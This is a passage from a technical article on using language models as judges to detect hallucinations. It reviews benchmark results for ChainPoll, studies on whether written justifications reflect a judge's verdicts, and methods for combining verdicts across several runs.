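The result was different on RAGTruth, a set of RAG responses labeled by human experts. The single prompt had the higher F1 score, 52.9 out of 100 against ChainPoll's 46.7. ChainPoll did better on question answering and news summaries, but when the task was to describe structured data in prose, it caught only 35% of the hallucinated texts, compared with 96% for the single prompt. The single-prompt figures came from earlier work, so the conditions may have differed.

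Researchers outside Galileo have used ChainPoll as a baseline for their own methods. *ReDeEP* (2024) reran it with a newer judge, GPT-4o-mini, on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller set of tasks with accurate reference documents. Three Llama models wrote the responses, and people labeled them. The paper also tested a single prompt with the same judge. The table below gives its results. ChainPoll's F1 for Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth is missing from the paper, so that figure comes from *TPA* (2025), which lists the same baseline.

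| Dataset | Writer of the responses | ChainPoll, AUROC | ChainPoll, F1 | Single prompt, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.672 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.690 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.669 | 0.581 | 0.569 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B | 0.659 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 0.707 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Dolly | Llama 3 8B | 0.611 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

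All six AUROC scores are below the 0.789 that ChainPoll averaged on the closed-domain half of RealHall, despite the newer judge. ChainPoll usually scored higher than the single prompt, but by at most 0.044, and it scored lower once. RAGAS, the tool that missed the error about the second study, had a higher AUROC than ChainPoll in five of the six tests.

The gains look even smaller when measured by accuracy, which *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports for the two Llama 2 models. Its AUROC scores for ChainPoll match ReDeEP's, so it probably uses the same runs. On RAGTruth, ChainPoll raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 73.8% for the larger one. On Dolly, accuracy stayed at 62% for the smaller model and rose from 67% to 68% for the larger one. The Dolly scores are consistent with a test of 100 responses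 per model, in which case the one-point gain amounts to one more correct judgment.

These results do not prove that Friel and Sanyal's own version of ChainPoll would do so poorly. They had not printed their prompt, so other researchers may have used a weaker one, which the original ablation suggests can lower AUROC by 0.1. Those researchers also had an incentive to favor their own methods, because each later paper presented a competitor to ChainPoll. But ChainPoll differed from the single prompt in wording and also used several runs. If voting alone helped a lot, the gap between the two should have been larger.

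ChainPoll did worse on long chains of reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, tested it on solutions by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its AUROC was 0.586 for maths, 0.664 for science and 0.585 for questions that combine several facts. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by first using GPT-4o-mini to remove solutions with obvious flaws, so that the remaining errors would be ones that could mislead a human reader. They do not state which judge they used for ChainPoll or how many times they ran it.

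Using a better judge can help far more than running a weak one repeatedly. *TPA* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human labels on 82% of RAGTruth's 450 responses from Llama 2 7B. ChainPoll with GPT-4o-mini had agreed with them on 68.4% of what appear to be the same responses, only 1.4 points more than the single prompt.

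## What the written justification adds to a verdict

A judge's written justification may help it find the right verdict, or it may only make the verdict look better supported. In experiments, reasoning helps on checks that take several steps, but on simpler ones it often adds little and can hide the judge's doubt. The justification doesn't always show how the judge reached its verdict. This matters for voting because several justifications count as separate evidence only if each had a real chance of changing the verdict.

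### Why the order matters

A model writes from left to right, so an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. But the request for an explanation is in the prompt, so it can change the verdict even when the explanation comes second. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked for a bare yes or no, and another for a yes or no followed by an explanation. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the first prompt and 58.5% with the second. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell only from 2.4% to zero, so its balanced accuracy dropped from 86% to 71%.

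Jin and Chen think such prompts push models to find too many faults. But the effect depends on the model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict (23.2%, down from 25.6%). Comparisons of judges with and without explanations therefore mix the effect of the reasoning with the effect of the request to explain.

### Averaging instead of picking the likeliest verdict

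A judge's token probabilities contain more information than the verdict it prints. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how useful that information is and how reasoning affects it. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the specialised judge Prometheus 2 7B.

Each judge compared two responses to the same prompt, and the researchers checked its choice against human preferences. The pairs came from the benchmarks RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the annotators were unanimous). The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. It did each with and without first writing a brief explanation.

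The researchers then took a score from each judgment in two ways. They picked the most likely score, as greedy decoding does, and they averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. The two responses tie on the most likely score, which is 7 for both, but A wins on the average, 7.4 to 5.4.

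Averaging over the possible scores was more accurate than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because averaging breaks ties. When GPT-4o and Llama scored RewardBench responses separately and without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, averaging received 72% of the available credit for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for calling a tie.

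With averaging, judging without reasoning also beat judging with it in 30 of the 40 comparisons that involved scores. These are the RewardBench accuracies for responses scored separately:

| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Average score, with reasoning | Average score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
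| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's performance. It lowered the small judges' performance by 7 to 11 points when the researchers averaged the scores, but by only 2 or 3 points when they took the most likely score.

By contrast, reasoning usually helped when the judge had to name the better response without scoring either. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench. Without reasoning, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, far below chance. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that weighing two responses at once is hard for a small model, so reasoning helps more than it hurts.

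### How reasoning hides doubt

Reasoning before the verdict loses information about the judge's uncertainty. Before it writes anything, a judge may give both verdicts a substantial probability. Once it has written "Visitors first climbed the tower in May", it is almost certain to answer "yes", because that verdict follows from the sentence. The final verdict probabilities don't show the earlier uncertainty about which sentence the judge would write.

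If r stands for one possible justification, the overall probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = Σ_r P(r) × P(yes | r)

Suppose 70% of a judge's justifications rely on the public opening and lead to "yes" with probability 0.98, while the other 30% rely on the inauguration and lead to "yes" with probability 0.03. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.70, but a single run will show a probability of either 0.98 or 0.03.

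Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning before judging narrowed the spread of judgments in every setting for both models they measured, GPT-4o and Llama. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it scored responses separately and from 0.065 to 0.002 when it named the better response.

They generated only one justification for each judgment, by greedy decoding, so they didn't test voting. But sampling several justifications should restore some of the doubt, since some runs will rely on March and others on May. The vote share then estimates the sum above. Part of the gain from voting may therefore be information that the reasoning had hidden. A judge that doesn't reason can supply similar information in a single call, if the developer can see its token probabilities.

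These results carry over only partly to a judge that answers yes or no. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one is the one above 50%, so averaging can't change the verdict and can only give a finer score for ranking texts. The study also tested general preferences, not factual errors, and its judges were asked for only brief explanations.

### Taking the explanation away

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removed the explanation from the verdicts of 13 judges, including newer ones such as GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and may call a tie. It contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers whichever answer comes first both times. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version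 and from a single model in the hard version.

The original prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, and the new one for the verdict alone. The averages below weight the 13 judges equally:

| | Contradictory pairs, with explanation | Contradictory pairs, verdict alone | Judges that became less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy version** | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10 of 13 |
| **Hard version** | 41.3% | 43.6% | 7 of 13 |

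The averages change little, but individual models change a lot, in both directions. On the hard version, removing explanations raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3 30B contradicted itself from 41.3% to 64.9%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 46.7% to 34.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation more. But GPT-4o mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard version, also did better without explanations, so ability can't fully explain the difference.

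On factuality questions, one of SAGE's five categories, dropping the explanation made 7 of the 13 judges less consistent in the easy version and 9 in the hard one, which slightly favours explanations.

The experiment may understate the value of reasoning, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason internally before they reply, and the new prompt may have removed only their visible explanation. The experiment also measured consistency, not accuracy. Across the 13 judges, those with fewer contradictions also tended to make fewer errors on labeled questions (rank correlation 0.89), but this doesn't show that a prompt that makes a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

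Writing criteria before judging also helped. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, contradictions fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues think that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next.

### When fluent reasoning misleads a judge

Reasoning that comes before a verdict can also lead a judge to the wrong one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of the model that produced it. This is indirect evidence about justifications because the judges wrote no reasoning of their own, but a judge that writes a justification first also reaches its verdict after fluent argument.

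The researchers took 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical, and tested ten judges. These are some of their results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where Qwen3 8B had answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%:

| Writer of the answers | Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Verdicts correct, answer only | Verdicts correct, with reasoning |
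|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3 8B | 46.6% | 94.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

The weak judge accepted almost any answer that came with reasoning. Claude used the weak model's reasoning to find mistakes, but the stronger model's reasoning misled Claude too. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong.

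On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, the weak judge, Qwen3 8B, caught 18 of the 30 wrong answers when given only the answer, but only 4 when also given the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 57%. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have done about as well.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 18.4% with them at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% with them at the end. Making all four sentences false did not lower acceptance further (23.4% when they came at the start). GPT-4o seems to have judged the answers partly by how smoothly the reasoning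 read.

A model's reasoning appears to be about as persuasive to the model just after it answers as it is to an outside judge. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B approved 61.4% of its answers when it judged them straight after producing them, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and received the same kind of reasoning. Only 36.6% of the answers were correct.

### Verdicts settled before the reasoning

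A model may have almost chosen its answer before it starts to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of two-option question, including whether a statement about history contains an anachronism and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

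The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" (μ_yes) and for those it answered "no" (μ_no), and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

To predict the final answer to a new question, they measured how closely the activations aligned with w. The AUROC of these predictions was about 0.99 or higher for anachronisms and social norms, 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of statements about sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic.

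Logic was also where reasoning helped most. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. ChainPoll's results fit this pattern, since a better reasoning prompt helped far more with passages that required calculation than with trivia. Writing out its reasoning may therefore help a judge much more when it has to combine several facts than when it checks a date from memory.

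Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and let the model finish its response. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A judge that hardly needs a justification to answer correctly can therefore still be misled by a bad one.

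Finally, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations while the model was writing, which often reversed its answer. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. Asked whether Lionel Messi could have shot a free throw, the altered model wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

The evidence that w causes the answer is weaker than the evidence that it predicts the answer. The researchers kept adding w until the end of the response, so they may have influenced the final answer directly. In a model trained to reason at length, they could still predict some answers in advance but could rarely reverse them, so their results may not apply to today's strongest judges.

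### Justifications that don't match the verdict

If a justification reported the real reasons for a verdict, irrelevant information should not change the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models. In most of the experiments, a judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers changed only the labels, for example by attributing one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older program.

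"Rationalization bias" is the paper's term for a judge giving plausible reasons that did not determine its verdict. Even where the false labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are suspiciously high because, by the paper's formula, they mean the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two texts about the same summaries.

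Another of the researchers' results is easier to interpret. They showed a judge false labels, then revealed the true ones without changing the summaries. The judge changed its verdict 75–85% of the time, both with a plain prompt and with one that listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency. It did so only 5–22% of the time with a third prompt, which made it write notes with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then give a verdict.

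The order of the verdict and explanation may explain part of the difference. In Tapwal and colleagues' published templates, the first two prompts put the verdict before the explanation, while the third requires the evidence first. The third prompt also produced more ties, which is reasonable for paraphrases but might not be for other texts. They give no confidence intervals and tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

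Some justifications contradict the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether the explanation in each LLM-written code review supported the review's yes-or-no verdict. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's reviews and 147 in Gemini's, or about 2% and 5% given the size of the dataset. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the program and then explained why the program was fine. In 88% of Gemini's contradictions, it did the reverse, accepting the program and then describing faults in it.

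A correct verdict can also come with a wrong justification. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation gave the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. This measure may be too strict. In one example, a program that should count a number's digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. GPT-4o identified the faulty condition but classified it as missing logic instead of a wrong value, so Jin and Chen counted the explanation as a mismatch.

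### Several justifications, one piece of evidence

Suppose that half of all replies contain a hallucination and that a judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not they do. One "yes" verdict then puts the odds of a hallucination at 4 to 1. If five runs were independent, five "yes" verdicts would raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if the judge had settled on "yes" before it wrote anything, all five runs would return the same verdict, even if their justifications cited different facts in different words, and the odds would still be only 4 to 1.

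Real judges fall between these extremes. When runs disagree, what the judge wrote probably affected the verdict, because the prompt was the same each time. When all the runs agree, either each line of reasoning led to the same verdict or the reasoning made no difference, and the votes alone can't show which.

A developer can get some idea of how much a judge's justifications affect its verdicts by using Cox and colleagues' test, which involves replacing the justifications with an ellipsis and asking for the verdicts again. If the verdicts hardly ever change, more justifications will add little evidence. The test is rough, since a judge may reach the same verdict with or without reasoning.

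### Why a justification can still be useful

Friel and Sanyal value ChainPoll's justifications even if they don't show how the model reached its verdict, because a sound argument is useful to a reader however the judge came to write it. A justification that correctly cites the leaflet's "15 May" is equally useful whether the judge found the date before or after it settled on "yes". Cox and colleagues also accept that reasoning towards an answer the model has already chosen can be useful when the answer is right.

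This defence depends on the reader being able to check the argument. Checking is easiest for closed-domain hallucinations, where a justification can quote the reference text. For an open-domain claim, the reader may not know whether a premise is true, and an invented premise can sound as convincing as a true one. The reader also needs only one sound argument. Four more versions of it do not make the leaflet's date more certain, although another run might notice a different error.

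Sometimes a computer can do the checking. In a further experiment, Jin and Chen asked the models to correct any program they rejected, then ran both versions on tests. The researchers overturned the rejection if the original passed and the correction failed or behaved no differently. On HumanEval, this cut the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%.

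## How verdicts and justifications are combined

After several runs, a program has to combine the verdicts into one result. The simplest method is to count votes, but it can also use the judge's confidence, its reasons or the words it marked as wrong. The choice of method matters most when the verdicts are almost evenly split.

### Seven runs on one reply

Suppose a judge checks the Eiffel Tower reply against the leaflet, which gives 15 May as the opening date and doesn't mention the height. The right verdict is "yes". In each of seven runs, the judge also states how confident it is in its verdict:

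| Run | Main reason | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leaflet gives 15 May as the opening date | "Yes" | 90% |
| 2 | The leaflet gives 15 May as the opening date | "Yes" | 90% |
| 3 | The leaflet doesn't mention the height | "Yes" | 80% |
| 4 | The company finished the tower in March | "No" | 70% |
| 5 | The company finished the tower in March | "No" | 70% |
| 6 | 330 metres is the right height | "No" | 70% |
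| 7 | "Opened" can refer to the inauguration | "No" | 60% |

The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Score for "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.43 | "No" |
| Vote share with a threshold of 0.4 | 0.43 | "Yes" |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.56 | "Yes" |
| Votes weighted mildly by confidence | 0.48 | "No" |
| Votes weighted strongly by confidence | 0.84 | "Yes" |

### Moving the threshold

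Let v_i be 1 if run i answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The vote share over n runs is

s = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} v_i

A majority vote returns "yes" if s is above 0.5, and an odd number of runs prevents ties. The developer can instead choose another threshold, t, and flag every reply for which s ≥ t. Lowering t catches more hallucinations but flags more clean replies.

Suppose each run has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to any hallucinated reply and a 20% chance of answering "yes" to any clean one. If the seven runs are independent, the error rates are:

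| "Yes" votes needed | Hallucinations missed | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| 4 (majority) | 29.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 0.5% |

This judge is too lenient, so a threshold of three votes gives it a higher balanced accuracy than a majority does (88% against 84%). But three may not be the best threshold if hallucinations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies contain a hallucination, a threshold of three catches about 45 of them and flags 141 clean replies. A majority catches about 36 and flags only 32 clean replies. The developer has to decide whether catching nine more hallucinations is worth 109 more false alarms, and needs labeled examples to estimate these numbers.

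### Averaging scores

Some judges give a rating instead of a yes or no. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had a judge rate texts on a scale such as 1 to 5 and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability:

score = Σ_i p(s_i) × s_i

Here, p(s_i) is the probability that the judge gives the rating s_i. The aim was to break ties, since models usually give whole numbers and often favour one of them, such as 3.

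G-Eval uses chain-of-thought prompting to have the judge write a list of evaluation steps for the task, such as comparing the summary with the main points of the article. The judge then follows these steps for every text and fills in a form with scores only, so it writes no justification for individual texts.

GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times at a temperature of 1, counted how often each rating came up, and used the average as the score. If a text got a 4 in 12 runs and a 2 in the other 8, its score would be 3.2. If the only ratings are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the average is the share of "yes" votes. ChainPoll calculates its score this way, with written reasoning in each run.

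The averaging itself helped GPT-4 only slightly, raising its rank correlation with human ratings of factual consistency on SummEval from 0.501 to 0.507. It helped GPT-3.5 more, from 0.361 to 0.386. The choice of judge mattered far more than averaging. On QAGS, a benchmark for hallucinations in news summaries, the correlation was 0.611 for GPT-4 and 0.461 for GPT-3.5.

The formula also has a flaw, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustJudge*. A judge may give some probability to tokens that aren't ratings, so the probabilities of the ratings may not add up to 1. If "4" has a probability of 0.9 and the rest goes to ordinary words, the score is 3.6, although no other rating has any probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula that avoids this by dividing each rating's probability by the sum of all the ratings' probabilities.

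TrustJudge also normalises the probabilities, and asks for ratings on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this scoring method and a new way of breaking ties in direct comparisons reduced contradictions between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

### Averaging over justifications

For a judge that reasons before it answers, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, sample K justifications and average the probability of "yes" that follows each one:

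score = (1/K) Σ_{i=1}^{K} P(yes | x, r_i)

Here, x is the text with its question and r_i is the i-th justification. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

Suppose the program in the example treats stated confidence as probability. A "no" with 70% confidence then means a 30% chance of "yes", and the average chance of "yes" is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 7, or 0.56. The "yes" side wins because its three runs are further from 50% than the four "no" runs.

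Token probabilities are often much closer to 0 or 1 after the judge has written its reasoning. If "yes" had a probability of 0.98 after each of the first three justifications and 0.03 after each of the other four, the average would be 0.44. The vote share would be 0.43, so averaging would add little.

*G-VEval* (2024), a method for rating image captions, uses the expected score after only one explanation, on the grounds that the score hardly varies from one explanation to another. That wouldn't work for the Eiffel Tower reply, where different explanations lead to opposite verdicts.

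Zhang and colleagues trained small Gemma models to check solutions to maths problems, answering "yes" if a solution is correct. They usually averaged the scores over 32 justifications. One solution with an algebra mistake got an average score of 0.438, which is below 0.5 but high enough to suggest that many of the justifications missed the mistake and that a single run could easily have approved the solution.

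With Gemma models of three sizes, averaging over two justifications beat one greedy justification on GSM8K, and averaging over more helped further. Using the largest model to choose among 16 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of this gain comes from training, since the trained models also beat an untrained judge, the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was also given 32 votes. The results are for mathematics, where reasoning tends to help most, and may not carry over to checks of simple facts.

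### Weighting votes by confidence

A program can also give confident runs a larger vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, ask the model to assess each run after it has finished, and turn the confidence c_i of run i into a weight:

w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins:

â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a) × w_i

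T works like a sampling temperature, but it applies to votes instead of tokens. When T is very high, all runs have the same weight, as in an ordinary vote. When it is close to zero, only the most confident run counts. In the example, the "yes" runs have 48% of the weight at T = 1 and 84% at T = 0.1, so the choice of T decides the verdict. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of their questions.

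They tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions and measured how many ordinary votes it would take to match ten weighted ones. They also measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question, which would happen 50% of the time if confidence scores were random.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Right answer more confident | Saving in runs |
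|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| The model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the run's text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when the model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

With the last method, ten weighted runs did as well, on average, as 18.6 unweighted ones. But when both approaches used ten runs, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms.

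The best-calibrated method was the least useful for weighting votes. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a model got easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, it could be calibrated by giving every answer to an easy question 95% confidence and every answer to a hard one 5%. These scores would be useless as vote weights, because all the answers to a question would have the same weight.

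In 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that weighting by the probability of the text made almost no difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues think the scores were too similar, and that a suitable T fixes this by enlarging the small differences between them. When the probability of the text was used as the measure of confidence, the formula above raised the saving from 24% to 31%.

There is also some evidence that the confidence scores reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two human evaluators, who didn't know the scores, found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. However, the experiments didn't cover judges of factuality. A judge that has learned a wrong date may be most confident when it relies on that date, and weighting by confidence would then strengthen the error.

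### Comparing the reasons

All these rules ignore whether two runs gave the same reason for their verdict. Comparing reasons is harder than counting verdicts, because two justifications can make the same point in different words. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Models*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2024) let the model pick the most consistent of its several free-form responses. A developer could use this method to choose which justification to show a user.

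RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation) compares reasoning in more detail. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. It checks a model's answers by resampling the model that wrote them, so it does not combine a judge's verdicts.

One of their examples is the question of which city is home to the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of the four responses named New York City, so a vote would seem fairly safe. But those three responses were each about a different company: Smith Barney, the advertising agency Ogilvy, and "Smith & Nance". New York City was wrong, and the disagreement about the company was a better sign of the error than the answers were.

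RACE takes one main response and five samples. A small language model first reduces each line of reasoning to its essential steps, and the program then adds up four scores:

- **Reasoning consistency:** how strongly the sampled reasoning contradicts each step of the main reasoning, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer.
- **Answer uncertainty:** how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning.
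- **Alignment:** how uncertain a model is about the words of the sampled answers after it has read the main reasoning.
- **Coherence:** the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that are missing from the essential steps, which suggests speculation.

If C_j is step j of the main reasoning, w_j its weight and R_i the i-th of N sampled lines of reasoning, the first score is

S = Σ_j w_j × (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} δ(C_j, R_i)

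where δ is the probability, according to a small classifier, that the two contradict each other. A high total means that the main answer is probably a hallucination.

Wang, Su and colleagues tested RACE on seven reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 over the 28 combinations, compared with 0.76 for SINdex, the method RACE uses to measure answer uncertainty. RACE had the highest score in 27 of the 28. On HotpotQA, reasoning consistency alone did about as well as full RACE for one model and was up to 3.1 points worse for the other four models in that experiment.

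The first step, reducing the reasoning, is essential. When the researchers compared the models' full reasoning on HotpotQA instead, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.66. Long reasoning contains many false starts, and two runs can go through different ideas before reaching the same argument.

In runs 1 and 3, the judge gives different reasons for "yes", but both are right because the reply has two faults. A program that required identical reasons would wrongly treat this difference as a warning sign. RACE checks for contradictions, so it shouldn't flag such differences, but Wang, Su and colleagues didn't test it on verdicts.

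### Marking the faulty words

Some judges have to mark the words that are wrong. A program can then count the votes for each word separately, but a majority is harder to reach. In the seven runs, "March" gets two votes and "330 metres" gets one. Suppose two of the "no" runs had also marked an error, one in the date and the other in the height. Five of the seven runs would then report a hallucination, but the date would have only three votes and the height two, both short of the four needed for a majority. Lowering the threshold, even to a single vote, would help but would also produce more false alarms.

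Researchers often score marked words by their overlap with the words that people marked:

overlap = (words marked by both) / (words marked by either)

If people mark "March" and "330 metres" and the judge marks "in March 1889", the two selections share one of five distinct words, an overlap of 20%.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a system for a competition on this task, which covered 14 languages and counted characters instead of words. Their system resamples the writer and combines the results in four steps:

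1. Generate alternative answers to the original question.
2. Match each token of the original answer with the most similar token in each alternative, and record the similarity.
3. Take the median similarity for each token, and mark the token as hallucinated if the median is below a threshold.
4. Mark a word if most of its tokens are marked.

The median limits the influence of a few odd answers. If a token's similarities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the median is 0.8 and the mean is 0.58. On the development data, switching from the mean to the median raised the average overlap from 38.6% to 39.5%, and voting within words raised it to 40.4%.

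On the ten main languages, the final system had an average overlap of 40.9%, little better than marking every character (37.5%). It reached 46.9% when GPT-4o mini wrote the alternative answers. Asking GPT-4o mini to mark the errors directly, with a two-step prompt, scored 51.7%. But comparing answers scored higher in some languages, including Finnish, where it reached 60.1% and the two-step prompt reached 53.8%. Wastl and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini could answer the Finnish questions correctly but was worse at locating errors in an answer it hadn't written.

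A majority vote can fail even when some of the judge's runs are correct. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that when a model reasons about the same text several times, at least one attempt may be correct. But if each run has a 20% chance of marking exactly the right words, seven independent runs will include at least one correct result 79% of the time, and a majority of four or more only 3% of the time. When the correct runs are in the minority, a program needs the labels to pick them out.

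Su and colleagues therefore used the good runs for training. Their method, RL4HS, rewards the model for marking the same words as the human labels, which should make correct runs more common. The reward is an F1 score, which falls both when the model misses faulty words and when it marks sound ones. On RAGTruth, RL4HS beat both existing reasoning models and models trained to imitate labeled examples. A later method, *SOPO* (2026), uses a similar reward and explicitly sets it to 1 when the text is clean and the model marks nothing.

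This kind of training needs labels for individual words, which are hard to produce automatically. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a small model to write hallucinated training texts. Because that model can't reliably mark its own false claims, the method rewards the detector only for a correct yes-or-no verdict.

The reasoning also has to refer to the source. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) found that when trained detectors made wrong predictions, their reasoning often lacked explicit evidence from the source text. A run that quotes "15 May" from the leaflet may therefore deserve more weight than one that only asserts the date is wrong.

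### Stopping once the vote is settled

If the first four of seven planned runs agree, the remaining three can't change the majority, so a program can stop. It can save more runs by stopping once the majority is unlikely to change. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues call this adaptive consistency in *Let's Sample Step by Step*. Their program samples answers to a question until they agree enough, so it uses more runs on questions where the model's answers vary more.

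For a yes-or-no verdict, a simple version starts by treating every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k identical verdicts in a row, the probability that this verdict is the judge's more common one is

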